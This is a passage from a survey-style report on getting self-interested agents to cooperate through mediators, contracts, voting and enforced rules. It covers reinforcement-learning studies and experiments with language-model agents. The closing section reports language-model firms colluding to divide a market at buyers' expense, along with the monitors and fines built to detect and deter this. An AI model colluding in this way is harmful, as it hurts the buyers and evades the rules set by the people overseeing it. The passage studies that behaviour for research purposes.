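Ivanov and colleagues added two constraints. An agent that commits should do at least as well as it would by leaving, and an agent that stays out should do no better than it would by joining. On average over the groups that form,

$$V_i(C) \ge V_i(C \setminus \{i\}) \quad \text{for } i \in C,$$
$$V_j(C \cup \{j\}) \ge V_j(C) \quad \text{for } j \notin C.$$

The mediator learns to satisfy these by changing how much weight it puts on each agent's reward. When it acts for agent $i$, it maximizes

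$$\sum_{j \in C} r_j + \lambda_i r_i - \sum_{j \notin C} \mu_j r_j.$$

The weight $\lambda_i$ rises when agent $i$ would do better outside, and $\mu_j$ rises when outsider $j$ would do worse by joining. Both fall once the agents prefer to commit.

With three agents, the ideal constrained mediator always contributes when all three commit, but only 75% of the time when two do. The agent that stays out then gains $0.75 \times 4/3 = 1$, the same as it would gain by joining. When two agents committed, the trained mediator contributed 77% of the time, close to the ideal 75%.

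The table gives the share of the possible welfare gain that each mediator achieved, and how often agents committed. The multiplier was 2 with three or ten agents and 5 with twenty-five.

| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Naive mediator | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Constrained mediator | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Commitment, naive | 66% | 16% | 12% |
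| Commitment, constrained | 92% | 96% | 93% |

A simpler way to deter free-riding would be for the mediator to contribute only if every agent commits. A lone holdout would then get nothing, but one faulty agent could end cooperation altogether. And if ten agents each independently commit about 96% of the time, all ten commit only 67% of the time. With 25 agents at about 93%, all commit only 18% of the time.

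The constrained mediator reacts less severely. If one agent out of $N$ stays out, the mediator can contribute for the rest with a probability of up to

$$q = \frac{N(m-1)}{m(N-1)}$$

without making it profitable to stay out. This is 0.56 for the ten agents and 0.83 for the twenty-five. If the ten agents commit independently, a mediator that follows this rule would contribute about 85% of the time overall, and the trained mediator did so 86% of the time. The welfare that the constrained mediator failed to achieve may therefore be mostly the price of deterring the few agents that still refused.

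Ivanov and colleagues stress that the mediator doesn't punish outsiders and only cooperates less often when some agents stay out. That is true in this game, where the mediator can affect outsiders only by withholding contributions. But the mediator's negative weight on outsiders' rewards would also favour harming them directly if the game allowed it, at least until they preferred to join.

This kind of delegation might also have worked for Orange's operators, but Marjou and colleagues tested only free, recommended and imposed rules. If three of the four operators delegated, the mediator had them take turns as host, and the host couldn't turn away the fourth operator's customers, the fourth would pay 0.01 a night rather than the 0.26 it would pay as a member. Staying out would no longer be cheaper if the mediator had every operator run its own network on at least 28% of nights. The three members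 would then pay about 0.50 a night, still well below the 0.90 each would pay operating alone.

### Committing for longer

The mediator can bring about more cooperation if agents commit to it for several rounds at a time. Ivanov and colleagues used a two-round game in which the first agent lost 1 point from mutual cooperation in round one and gained 2 points from it in round two. When agents could decide again each round, the first agent committed in round one only 1% of the time. When they had to decide once for both rounds, it committed 99% of the time, because it gained 1 point overall.

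They also tested a ten-round public-goods game where agents could contribute half of what they held in each round and carried their returns into the next. The table gives the share of the possible gain that agents achieved.

| | 3 agents, deciding each round | 3 agents, deciding once | 10 agents, deciding each round | 10 agents, deciding once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
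| Naive mediator | 0.145 | 0.963 | 0.000 | 0.788 |
| Constrained mediator | 0.478 | 0.986 | 0.729 | 0.787 |

Growth explains why the naive mediator did so well with three agents that decided once. If all three contribute in every round, each agent's holding grows from 1 to about 58. If one never contributes, it ends with about 16 and the other two with about 5 each. An agent that chooses once for the whole game therefore does much better by committing than by free-riding. An agent that can decide each round can immediately save a sixth of its holding by skipping one. When one agent free-rides throughout, the group achieves 13% of the possible gain, close to the naive mediator's 14.5%.

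The constrained mediator only partly solved the three-agent game when agents could decide each round whether to let it act for them. Ivanov and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. They gave each constraint a single weight for the whole game, although the temptation to leave the mediator may vary between rounds. A mediator that has to satisfy every agent in every round may also have less room to improve welfare. With ten agents, about a fifth of the gain remained unrealized even when agents committed to the mediator for the whole game.

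### When the best total needs a victim

Maximizing the total can also lead agents to avoid the mediator. In one variant of the dilemma, B can also sacrifice itself, which gives A 5 points and B nothing. The other payoffs are the same as in the table at the start. The total of 5 is higher than the 4 from mutual cooperation, so the naive mediator learned to sacrifice B. In response, B committed only 0.2% of the time, and both agents ended up defecting.

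The constrained mediator learned to choose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and the sacrifice outcome about 40%. Both agents committed at least 98% of the time, and welfare rose to about 4.35. The theoretical maximum under voluntary delegation is 4.5, which comes from an equal mix of the two outcomes. B then averages 1, the same as it gets from mutual defection. A mediator that could force B to take part could reach 5, but B would get nothing.

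Ivanov and colleagues call their mediator fair because no agent that commits should do worse than it would alone. This standard is weak because it allows very unequal payoffs. With the learned mix, A averages about 3.2 points and B only 1.2. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a learned mediator the goal of fairness instead. The mediator chooses which agents lead, and can reward an agent that led fairly by choosing it again. This incentive disappears at the end of the game, when there are no more turns as leader to earn.

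### Helping those who delegate instead of punishing those who don't

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways to get agents to delegate to a mediator. One, the "punishing mediator", maximizes welfare if everyone delegates. If anyone doesn't, it uses the agents that did to make the others as badly off as possible, however much this harms the agents it acts for.

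The Pareto Mediator first asks each agent for an action and whether it wants to delegate. It works out what everyone would get from the submitted actions $s$, then looks for better actions $s'$ for the group $D$ that delegated:

$$\max_{s'} \sum_{i \in D} u_i(s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i(s') \ge u_i(s) \text{ for every } i \in D.$$

Agents that don't delegate keep the actions they submitted. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both agents submit "defect" and delegate, the mediator raises each agent's payoff from 1 to 2. If A submits "defect" and B submits "cooperate", the mediator changes nothing, because A already gets 3 and any other outcome would give it less. Both agents therefore do best to submit "defect" and delegate.

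With two agents, delegating an action is never worse than playing it directly, because the mediator changes nothing if only one agent delegates and guarantees each at least its original payoff if both do. McAleer and colleagues note that this can fail with more agents. In the public-goods game, if three agents submit "don't contribute" and two of them delegate, the Pareto Mediator contributes for those two, and the third gains 4/3 by staying out, just as it does under the naive mediator.

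They tested both mediators in four settings with learning agents:

- In games with random payoffs, the punishing mediator matched the Pareto Mediator when there were two agents with two actions each, but fell behind as the number of agents or actions grew.
- In a matching game, where agents score only if they choose each other, the Pareto Mediator paired up those left over. Its advantage grew with the number of agents.
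- In a restaurant game based on Yelp ratings, agents chose among 300 restaurants with between 1 and 10 places each. The Pareto Mediator moved agents from full restaurants to ones they liked at least as much, given the crowding. The punishing mediator sent everyone who had delegated to a restaurant that an outsider had chosen.
- In Cleanup, two agents could eat apples or clean a river so that more apples grew. With the Pareto Mediator, they learned to delegate every time, and both the average and the lower of their two rewards rose well above the level without a mediator. They never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator.

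The way agents learn puts the punishing mediator at a disadvantage. If ten agents each delegate half the time while they explore, all ten do so about once in a thousand rounds. In nearly all the remaining rounds, the agents that delegated lose reward by punishing those that didn't. However, McAleer and colleagues tested only the most extreme form of punishment, which makes their comparison unfavorable to it. The constrained mediator of Ivanov and colleagues withholds just enough cooperation to deter free-riding, and still benefits the agents that commit. In Cleanup, McAleer and colleagues also trained the Pareto Mediator's cooperative policy to maximize total reward, with no explicit guarantee for each agent.

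The restaurant game also tested what happens when the mediator is wrong about agents' payoffs. When ratings captured what agents wanted, the Pareto Mediator did almost as well as a central planner that chose for everyone. The mediator did much better than the planner when private tastes mattered more than ratings, because agents that disliked its choices could stop delegating. This strongly supports voluntary mediators over imposed rules when nobody knows the agents' payoffs well.

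### A market with language-model agents

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested delegation among 18 agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods and gained points only by consuming the other two, so it had to trade. In a direct trade, an agent could take the other's goods without delivering its own. If both agents delegated, the mediator carried out the trade and neither could cheat. The agents had voted on the mediator's rules, as in the *CoopEval* benchmark of Tewolde and colleagues.

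The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight sets of rules, while Ng and Shen gradually added 16 programmed cheats. Honest agents averaged 1,556 points with the mediator, compared with 1,209 when they could only communicate. The second-highest average was 1,352, when agents could cut ties with bad partners, and the third was 1,288, under a regulator that fined and suspended agents. The regulator produced the most equal outcome, with a Gini coefficient (0 when everyone earns the same) of 0.07, compared with 0.22 with the mediator.

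It isn't clear how much of this gain came from preventing theft. Agents delegated 58% of trades, and Ng and Shen report no cheating in the rest. They suggest that the option to delegate deterred it. But agents with the mediator were already ahead, 359 points to 318, in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived. Agents that could only communicate also made more trades than those with the mediator, 12,563 against 8,330, but earned less. Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

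### Do mediators fail when interests clash?

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, argue that an altruistic third party may become ineffective when individual and collective interests conflict sharply. They retested Ivanov and colleagues' mediators in the dilemma used here, with 3 subtracted from every payoff. The naive mediator came second to their own method. The constrained mediator settled on neither cooperation nor defection, possibly because it estimated returns poorly and its goal shifted with the weights. Delegating is still never worse than playing alone in this game, so the failure comes from how the mediator was trained rather than from the idea of using one.

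Their hardest test was a game where each agent can yield or insist. If exactly one yields, it loses 1 point and the other gains 2. Otherwise both get 0. An agent always scores higher by insisting, whatever the other does, and no fixed pair of moves benefits both. Over 16 rounds, agents trained with Zhu and colleagues' method learned to take turns, while those with a mediator or other existing methods did much worse.

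A mediator can solve this game in theory. If both agents delegate, it flips a coin to decide who yields, so each gains half a point on average. If only one delegates, it insists on that agent's behalf. Delegating is then never worse than playing alone, just as in the dilemma. But maximizing the total doesn't lead a mediator to treat the agents evenly, because the total is 1 whoever yields. Ivanov and colleagues' standard design also picks each agent's move separately, so it can't use one coin flip for both. These design choices may explain the failure better than the conflict itself. No mediator can help if one agent's gain always equals the other's loss, because no agreement would leave both better off.

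In Zhu and colleagues' alternative, agents choose their own actions instead of having a mediator choose for them. Each agent proposes its next move, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment holds them to their proposals. If anyone refuses, all choose freely. In public-goods games with up to ten agents, the agents agreed more than 99% of the time. This method removes the altruistic third party but still needs something to enforce the agreement. The version that scaled this well also penalized agents during training for proposals that would leave anyone worse off, and a company might not want to build that penalty into its own agent.

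Agents could instead make promises that depend on one another's promises, but these can be circular. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of two retailers that each promise to undercut the other by 50 dollars, which no pair of prices can satisfy. A mediator avoids this problem by first checking which agents have delegated and then choosing their moves.

### What agents have to hand over

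Delegation works only if an agent can't pretend to delegate and then choose its own moves. Ivanov and colleagues ensure this by having the mediator carry out the moves centrally, and mention cryptography as a possible alternative. Central execution is easy for a trade within one platform, but Orange's operators would have to let an outside program control when their base stations switch on and off.

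The mediator also has to keep to its rule. This is easy in the two-agent dilemma, because when only one agent delegates, defecting is in that agent's interest. In the public-goods game with ten agents, a mediator acting for nine of them could raise their welfare by always contributing, but it has to not contribute 44% of the time so that the tenth has no reason to stay out. If it always contributes instead, more agents will stay out next time.

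Agents can learn the mediator's rule by trial and error if they play thousands of rounds, as they did in these experiments. In a single encounter, they need to know the rule beforehand, so the operator would have to publish it and let them check that the mediator follows it. A rule with random choices is harder to check from experience, because one round without a contribution could be due to chance or to the mediator not following the rule.

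Mediators also differ in the information they need. Peleg and Procaccia distinguish simple mediators, which observe only who has stayed out, from informed mediators, which also observe the outsiders' actions. A simple mediator is enough for the prisoner's dilemma. The Pareto Mediator needs to observe everyone's action before it acts, and it needs the payoffs of the agents it acts for. Ivanov and colleagues' mediator can act on what the committed agents observe, but its training uses the observations and rewards of all agents, including those that stay out. Competing companies may be reluctant to share this data.

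## Will language-model agents design and accept rules that bind them?

In most of the delegation experiments, researchers wrote the mediator's rule or trained it over thousands of games. Agents from different companies may have to agree on a rule before they have dealt with each other. Language-model agents can try to do this because they can read a description of a game, draft a rule for it and vote on each other's drafts.

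### Four dilemmas and a vote

Tewolde and colleagues tested this in four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma. The others were:

- **Public goods.** This is the game from the delegation experiments, here with three agents and a pot multiplied by 1.5. Each agent ends with 1.5 points if all contribute and 1 if none do.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, both sell at the lower one, but the cheaper seller gets 2 points more and the dearer one 2 less. If both name 5, either can gain a point by naming 4, and the same reasoning leads them down to 2.
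- **Trust game.** An investor decides whether to entrust most of its money to a partner, who quadruples what it receives and decides at the same time whether to share. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does. A partner that keeps a full investment gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a small open model. They told every model to maximise its own points and played the models against each other in every combination, producing more than 50,000 decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

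In one version of each game, every agent first designed a mediator by stating which action the mediator would take for the agents that delegate, depending on how many do. In another, every agent designed a contract that attached a whole number of points to each action. If the number is positive, the other agents give points to whoever takes that action. If it is negative, whoever takes the action gives points to the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, +2 for cooperating and 0 for defecting is enough incentive to cooperate, because a lone defector must then give the cooperator 2 points, as in the contract described earlier.

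The agents then saw all the proposals and approved as many as they liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. No agent had to accept the winning proposal. A contract took effect only if everyone signed, and each agent chose whether to delegate to the mediator.

Two other arrangements required no agreement. Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of playing again after each round, and they saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent games. A longer version of this record also included the games of that partner's earlier partners.

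### How much each arrangement helped

The table shows average welfare on a scale from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
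| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Contracts come out ahead of mediation almost entirely because of the public-goods game. Over the other three games, contracts average 0.78 and mediation 0.77.

Public goods was also the only game with three players, which makes cooperation harder to mediate. If only two agents delegate and the mediator contributes for both, each gets back the 1 point it gave up, so neither gains anything. A single agent that doesn't delegate can therefore end the cooperation. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, and at least one of them was in 70% of the possible groups of three, compared with 56% of the possible pairs.

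The ranking also changed in a fifth game, a stag hunt, where cooperation is already an equilibrium and agents only need to expect it of each other. Contracts did worst there, averaging 4.33 points out of 5, while reputation, the weakest mechanism in the dilemmas, did best with 4.96. GPT-4o and Qwen still had trouble with the game when they had contracts, possibly because the extra steps confused them.

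### The same guarantee, different results

In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, mediation and contracts can each sustain that outcome in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter kind of Nash equilibrium in which no agent relies on a threat it would not want to carry out. Repetition and the longer reputation record can do the same if another round is likely enough. The shorter record supports cooperation only as an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

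The proof has agents cooperate as long as everyone follows the plan and fall back on the bad equilibrium otherwise. With a mediator, the fallback is to defect for the agents that delegated if anyone stays out. With a contract, each agent that cooperates collects a large payment from every other agent, and the payments cancel out when all cooperate. Under repetition in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects gains 1 point now and loses 1 in every later round. If $\delta$ is the probability of another round, cooperating is worthwhile when

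$$1 \le \delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3 + \dots = \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds if $\delta$ is at least 1/2. The experiment used 0.8.

But the theorem covers only what is possible. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, and agents still have to find the better equilibrium. Tewolde suggests that the results differ because some mechanisms are easier to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, an agent has to read a history, guess from it what the partner is like and decide how to respond.

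The models' behaviour fits this explanation. Under reputation, they mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their written justifications, far more than under any other mechanism. They defected 80 to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, so a good record was still better than a bad one. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. The design may be partly at fault, since the agents had no way to agree on what should count as good behaviour.

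### Proposals, votes and holdouts

Most of the proposals were sound. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, between 80% and 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveler's dilemma and public goods. GPT-4o's designs often failed in both of those games, Qwen's often failed in the traveler's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's often failed in public goods. Contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant 94% of the time in public goods and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. Designing contracts for the trust game was harder, and every model except Claude succeeded only half to two-thirds of the time.

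A group needs only one good proposal, as long as its members recognise it. If each of two agents has an independent 80% chance of designing a sound mediator, at least one will do so 96% of the time. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90% of the time.

Mediation fell behind contracts at the acceptance stage. Agents signed the winning contract even more often than they had agreed on one, and the best action was then obvious. But GPT-4o and Qwen didn't reliably delegate to the winning mediator. In some cases, GPT-4o worked out that one action was dominant and still chose at random, to "stay unpredictable". In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that refuses to delegate to a sound mediator can only hurt itself, so this was a failure of reasoning rather than an attempt to free-ride.

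An agent can also lose by signing, since it may give up more under the contract than it gains from cooperation. In public goods, Qwen averaged 1.78 points under contracts, more than the 1.5 each agent gets when all contribute. Claude averaged 0.85, less than the 1 point each agent gets when nobody contributes, though its results varied widely between repeats. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Welfare measures only the total, so the high score for contracts doesn't show that every agent gained by signing.

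### When better-scoring models take over

On a real platform, users would probably drop agents that score badly. Tewolde and colleagues imitated this with replicator dynamics, a model of selection from evolutionary biology. All six models start with an equal share of the population. At each step, the share $x_i$ of model $i$ changes according to its average score $f_i$ against the current population:

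$$x_i \leftarrow \frac{x_i\, e^{0.1 f_i}}{\sum_j x_j\, e^{0.1 f_j}}.$$

The simulation ran for 1,000 steps. If one model keeps scoring half a point less than another, the ratio of its share to the other's falls by about 5% per step, or by a factor of 148 over 100 steps.

After selection, average welfare was 0.99 under repetition and 1.00 under both mediation and contracts. Without a mechanism, welfare fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. There is no figure for reputation because its scores don't come from fixed match-ups.

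Selection also reduced exploitation. In one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen's score fell from second-highest to second-lowest as the population changed.

None of the models learns during this process. The near-perfect scores come from populations in which the models that handled a mechanism badly have almost disappeared, so a platform that has to admit everyone may never reach such scores. All six were also general-purpose models, and a company could build an agent specifically to exploit its partners' contracts. Tewolde lists testing with such agents as ongoing work.

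### Contracts between learning agents

Reinforcement-learning agents can use contracts as well. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract and any other agent veto it. The contract transfers reward between agents depending on what they do, and can also transfer some on signing. If any agent refuses, they all play the original game.

Their theorem is stronger than the one for language models. If the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts and everyone can observe the state of the game, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible welfare, so the bad equilibria disappear. The reason is that the proposer only has to leave each other agent $j$ with the $V_j^0$ it would get without a contract. If $W^*$ is the highest possible total, the proposer can keep

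$$W^* - \sum_j V_j^0.$$

The proposer therefore wants the total to be as large as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, $W^*$ is 4 and the other agent's fallback is 1, so the proposer can get 3. It proposes a contract that makes defection unprofitable and transfers 1 point from the other agent to the proposer. The other agent gets 1, the same as it would without a contract.

The step that guarantees efficiency also gives one agent the whole gain. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail if several agents propose contracts, even though this might seem fairer, because an agent may use its own contract to improve what it would get by refusing someone else's. A designer could instead cap the payments, though this might reduce welfare.

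Learning to use contracts is difficult, because an agent can't judge an offer until it knows how everyone will play under it. Christoffersen and colleagues' training method, MOCA, first has the agents play under randomly chosen contracts. It then keeps their way of playing fixed and trains them only to propose and accept contracts. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups of two, four and eight agents all reached the highest possible welfare. In more complicated games, such as Cleanup, the groups did at least as well as a single program trained to control every agent, except in a two-agent game with so much food that there was hardly any dilemma.

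These agents had much less to design than the language models did. In Cleanup, the researchers had already decided that a contract would pay for removing waste, and the proposer chose only the price. The agents may have needed that help. When Zhu and colleagues ran MOCA on a prisoner's dilemma without hand-crafted contracts, the agents never found a contract that both would accept, and they ended up defecting.

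### Binding moves instead of payments

Zhu and colleagues proposed an alternative in which agents are bound to their proposed moves only if all of them commit. Each agent learns how its proposal affects the chance that the others will commit. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation and to defect if they reached no agreement.

The agents remained self-interested. They would also commit to a deal in which the partner cooperated and they defected. They refused to commit to cooperating while the partner defected, so a partner that always proposes to defect can't exploit them.

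Agents can make commitments without having anything to transfer, but commitments achieve less without transfers. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that no selfish agent in Cleanup would commit to cleaning the river, since cleaning earns it nothing. A contract can reward it for cleaning. Agents that commit to several moves at once can sometimes compensate each other by taking turns, as Zhu and colleagues' agents did, but only if each can do the other's job.

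### Choosing a group that can punish

An agent may also accept rules by choosing to join a group that has them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6. In one group, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 away.

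If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, an agent that contributes its 20 tokens gets back about 4.6 of them through the pot, so it saves about 15.4 by contributing nothing. It would lose 18 if each of the other six spent one token to punish it. That modest punishment is enough to make contributing the better choice, but each agent would rather the others spent the tokens.

| | Average contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Punishments per reward |
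|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

People in an earlier experiment with the same design contributed 18.3 tokens on average. By the end, 93% of them had moved to the group with sanctions, where they punished more often than they rewarded. All of the models, by contrast, rewarded more often than they punished.

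Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate while older kinds of model cooperate well. The results for o1-mini support this, but o3-mini with medium reasoning always chose sanctions and never free-rode. It contributed around half its tokens in nearly every round, apparently by habit.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether sanctions work on language models. GPT-4o chose the sanctioning group almost every time and hardly ever punished anyone, so fear of punishment probably isn't why it contributed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the models no goal, so they may have contributed out of a general tendency to be helpful. When Tewolde and colleagues later told newer models to maximise their own points, those without reasoning defected as consistently as those with it.

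### Electing a leader

Writing a rule takes effort, so a group may prefer to choose someone to do it. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) extends GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource that collapses if they take too much. Before each harvest, candidates published plans and the other agents voted. Each agent then decided privately how much to take. The winner couldn't punish anyone, so its plan was what this report calls a recommended rule.

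Faulkner and colleagues gave the candidates personalities that ranged from altruistic to competitive. Voters mostly chose candidates that cared about the group, and competitive ones often received no votes. Across 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders had 55.4% higher welfare than groups without a leader and 16.7% higher welfare than groups with a fixed leader.

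The comparison with fixed leaders depends on who the fixed leaders were. These are the results for eight GPT-4o agents told to be truthful:

| Leader | Welfare |
|---|---|
| None | 118 |
| Elected | 179 |
| Fixed, average of all four types | 167 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 |

Without the competitive leader, the average under fixed leaders would be 189, higher than under elections. Elections therefore seem to help mainly by keeping bad leaders out, which is useful when nobody knows the candidates' characters in advance. An operator that can appoint a reliably prosocial leader may do better without a vote. Harvests were also more equal under such a leader, scoring 0.97 on an index where 1 is perfect equality, compared with 0.79 under elections.

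The groups that held elections also contained four agents with leader personalities, whereas the others had one or none. Part of their gain over leaderless groups could come from having more agents inclined to protect the resource, regardless of who won.

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) combines elections and punishment in a public-goods game where language-model agents can elect managers and the experimenter sets how visible punishments are.

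### Voting against a necessary law

All these rules leave every agent better off, or at least no worse off, if the others comply. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studied laws that remove some agents from the group. The agents shared a GovSim fishery and wrote their laws as Python programs, which they tested in a sandbox and then voted on. Laws that passed applied to the agents themselves.

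When there were plenty of fish, self-government raised the community's chance of surviving with no one starving, from 52.5% to 75.0%. When the fishery couldn't feed everyone, the agents readily drafted laws to remove members but often voted those laws down, and the fishery collapsed. The agents seemed to understand the laws, since most voters who saw the full code described the removal in their own words.

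This reluctance depended on the setup rather than on a stable principle. Changing one sentence in Rehm's framing of the choice raised the agents' self-removal rate from 2.5% to 91%. Giving the community a treasury almost eliminated the question of who had to leave, much as a payment on signing can persuade an agent to accept a contract it would otherwise veto.

### Are chosen rules better than rules from outside?

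*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing rules that agents adopt themselves with rules imposed on them. Groups of six agents, all running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B, played a repeated public-goods game in which they could also pay to punish each other. Some groups had no rules. Others could propose amendments every ten rounds and adopt them by majority vote. A third set received fixed rules that an automated search had found beforehand by testing many candidates. The score combined productivity, survival and harm, with a maximum of about 0.60.

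| Pot multiplied by | No rules | Agents' own rules | Rules from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The outside rules required agents to contribute all 10 of their tokens each round and to spend 1 token punishing anyone who contributed less. These rules worked well with a multiplier of 1.5, the value used in the search. At 0.75, contributing destroys value, but the rules still required it. The agents that wrote their own rules knew the current multiplier and did better.

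That is a reason to update rules when circumstances change, which doesn't require a vote. Niranjani and colleagues didn't rerun the search with the new multiplier of 0.75. If they had, the resulting rules might well have dropped the demand to contribute.

They also report that agents never proposed costly punishment in thirty runs, and conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to legislate against their own members. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the thirty runs covered three environments and the punishment tokens existed only in the public-goods game. Agents also wrote a rule that set a 5% penalty for contributing too little. The agents were evidently willing to have penalties, but they didn't say who would carry them out.

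The outside rules had better enforcement, and the search had optimised them for the same score that Niranjani and colleagues used to judge the results. The two sets of rules therefore differed in content as well as origin. In Tewolde and colleagues' study, the agents always chose the mediator or contract themselves, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted a sound one as readily if the platform had supplied it.

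An experimenter could isolate the effect of choosing a rule by letting one group vote on it, then imposing the same rule, with the same enforcement, on a second group that had no say. Agents in both groups would need to be told to maximise their own points and given the same explanation of the rule. Without that shared explanation, the voters might do better only because drafting and debating the rule had helped them understand it.

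## Do written rules restrain language-model agents without penalties?

The easiest way to give a language-model agent a rule is to write it into the prompt, the text that tells the agent what to do. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether this is enough by comparing agents under no rules, a written prohibition, and monitored rules with fines. Cooperation between the agents is harmful here because two firms that ought to compete divide a market between them at the buyers' expense. The rules are meant to prevent this.

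### Dividing a market

In 2024, Lin and colleagues designed a market in which two firms, each run by a language model, can sell products A and B. In every round, each firm chooses how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total. A product's price is 100 minus half the quantity that the two firms make of it. One firm makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other has the opposite costs. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The firms can't send each other messages, but they see past quantities, prices and profits, and they keep notes for later rounds. The firms soon specialised, each in the product it made more cheaply.

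In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both prices are 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise to 70 and each earns 1,800. A firm could then gain another 200 by selling 20 units of its rival's product, which would cost the rival 600. The firms therefore face a social dilemma between themselves, which they can overcome because they meet every round.

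Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues sort the outcomes into tiers, from 0 for no evidence of collusion to 4 for severe collusion. The tier depends on how far two measures, specialisation and concentration, exceed their Nash levels. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their mean. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared shares of a product's sales. Specialisation more than 150% above its Nash level is enough to put an outcome in tier 4.

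### Warnings, fines and the way back

The written rule was a fixed notice in every prompt that prohibited firms from coordinating output, dividing the products among themselves or producing less to raise prices. It warned that someone might be monitoring them, but firms that ignored it faced no penalty, so it was a recommended rule.

Under the enforced rules, a program with fixed thresholds checked the market for four patterns: firms changing output in the same direction at once, outputs staying unusually similar, high concentration and high specialisation. A second program then applied penalties in steps:

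- A warning costs the firm nothing.
- A fine takes 35% of the firm's profit for the round, rising to 75% and then 100% for repeated violations, with a minimum of 200.
- A suspension stops the firm from producing anything for several rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds of improvement and can use it to lower its fine by one level. The firm gets no relief while concentration is above 0.65, meaning that one of the two firms sells more than 77% of a product. Each round's prompt included a notice showing both firms where they stood and how to recover.

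Three of the six pairings matched a model with itself (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the other three paired different models. Each pairing played 15 runs under each set of rules, for a total of 90 runs per set.

### When is a penalty large enough?

In a companion paper, *A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) describe the "or else" clause as what turns a norm into a rule. As with fines in the prisoner's dilemma, the clause deters a self-interested firm only if the expected penalty at least equals the gain from colluding:

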